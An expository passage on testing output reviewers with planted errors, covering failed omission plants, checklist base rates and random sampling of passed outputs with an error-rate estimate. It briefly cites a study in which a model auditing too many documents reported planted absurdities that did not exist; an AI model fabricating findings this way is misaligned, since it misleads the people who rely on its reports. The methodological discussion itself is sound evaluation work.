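Planting a convincing omission is particularly hard. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, and only 71 passed their checks. Most of the rest failed because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Telling the reviewer what to expect may also be unwise. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model that had to find planted absurdities in more documents than it could handle reported some that weren't there.

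The test also needs sound outputs, in realistic proportions. One of Asgari and colleagues' checklists rejected 94% of the sound reports, yet it would have been right 89% of the time on a test set in which 90% of the reports were flawed.

Planted errors can't reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. To find those, someone has to read a random sample of the outputs that passed. In the worked example, a sample of 200 of the 885 passed outputs would contain about seven errors. That is enough to estimate the 3.4% error rate with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, as long as the reader doesn't miss the errors too.
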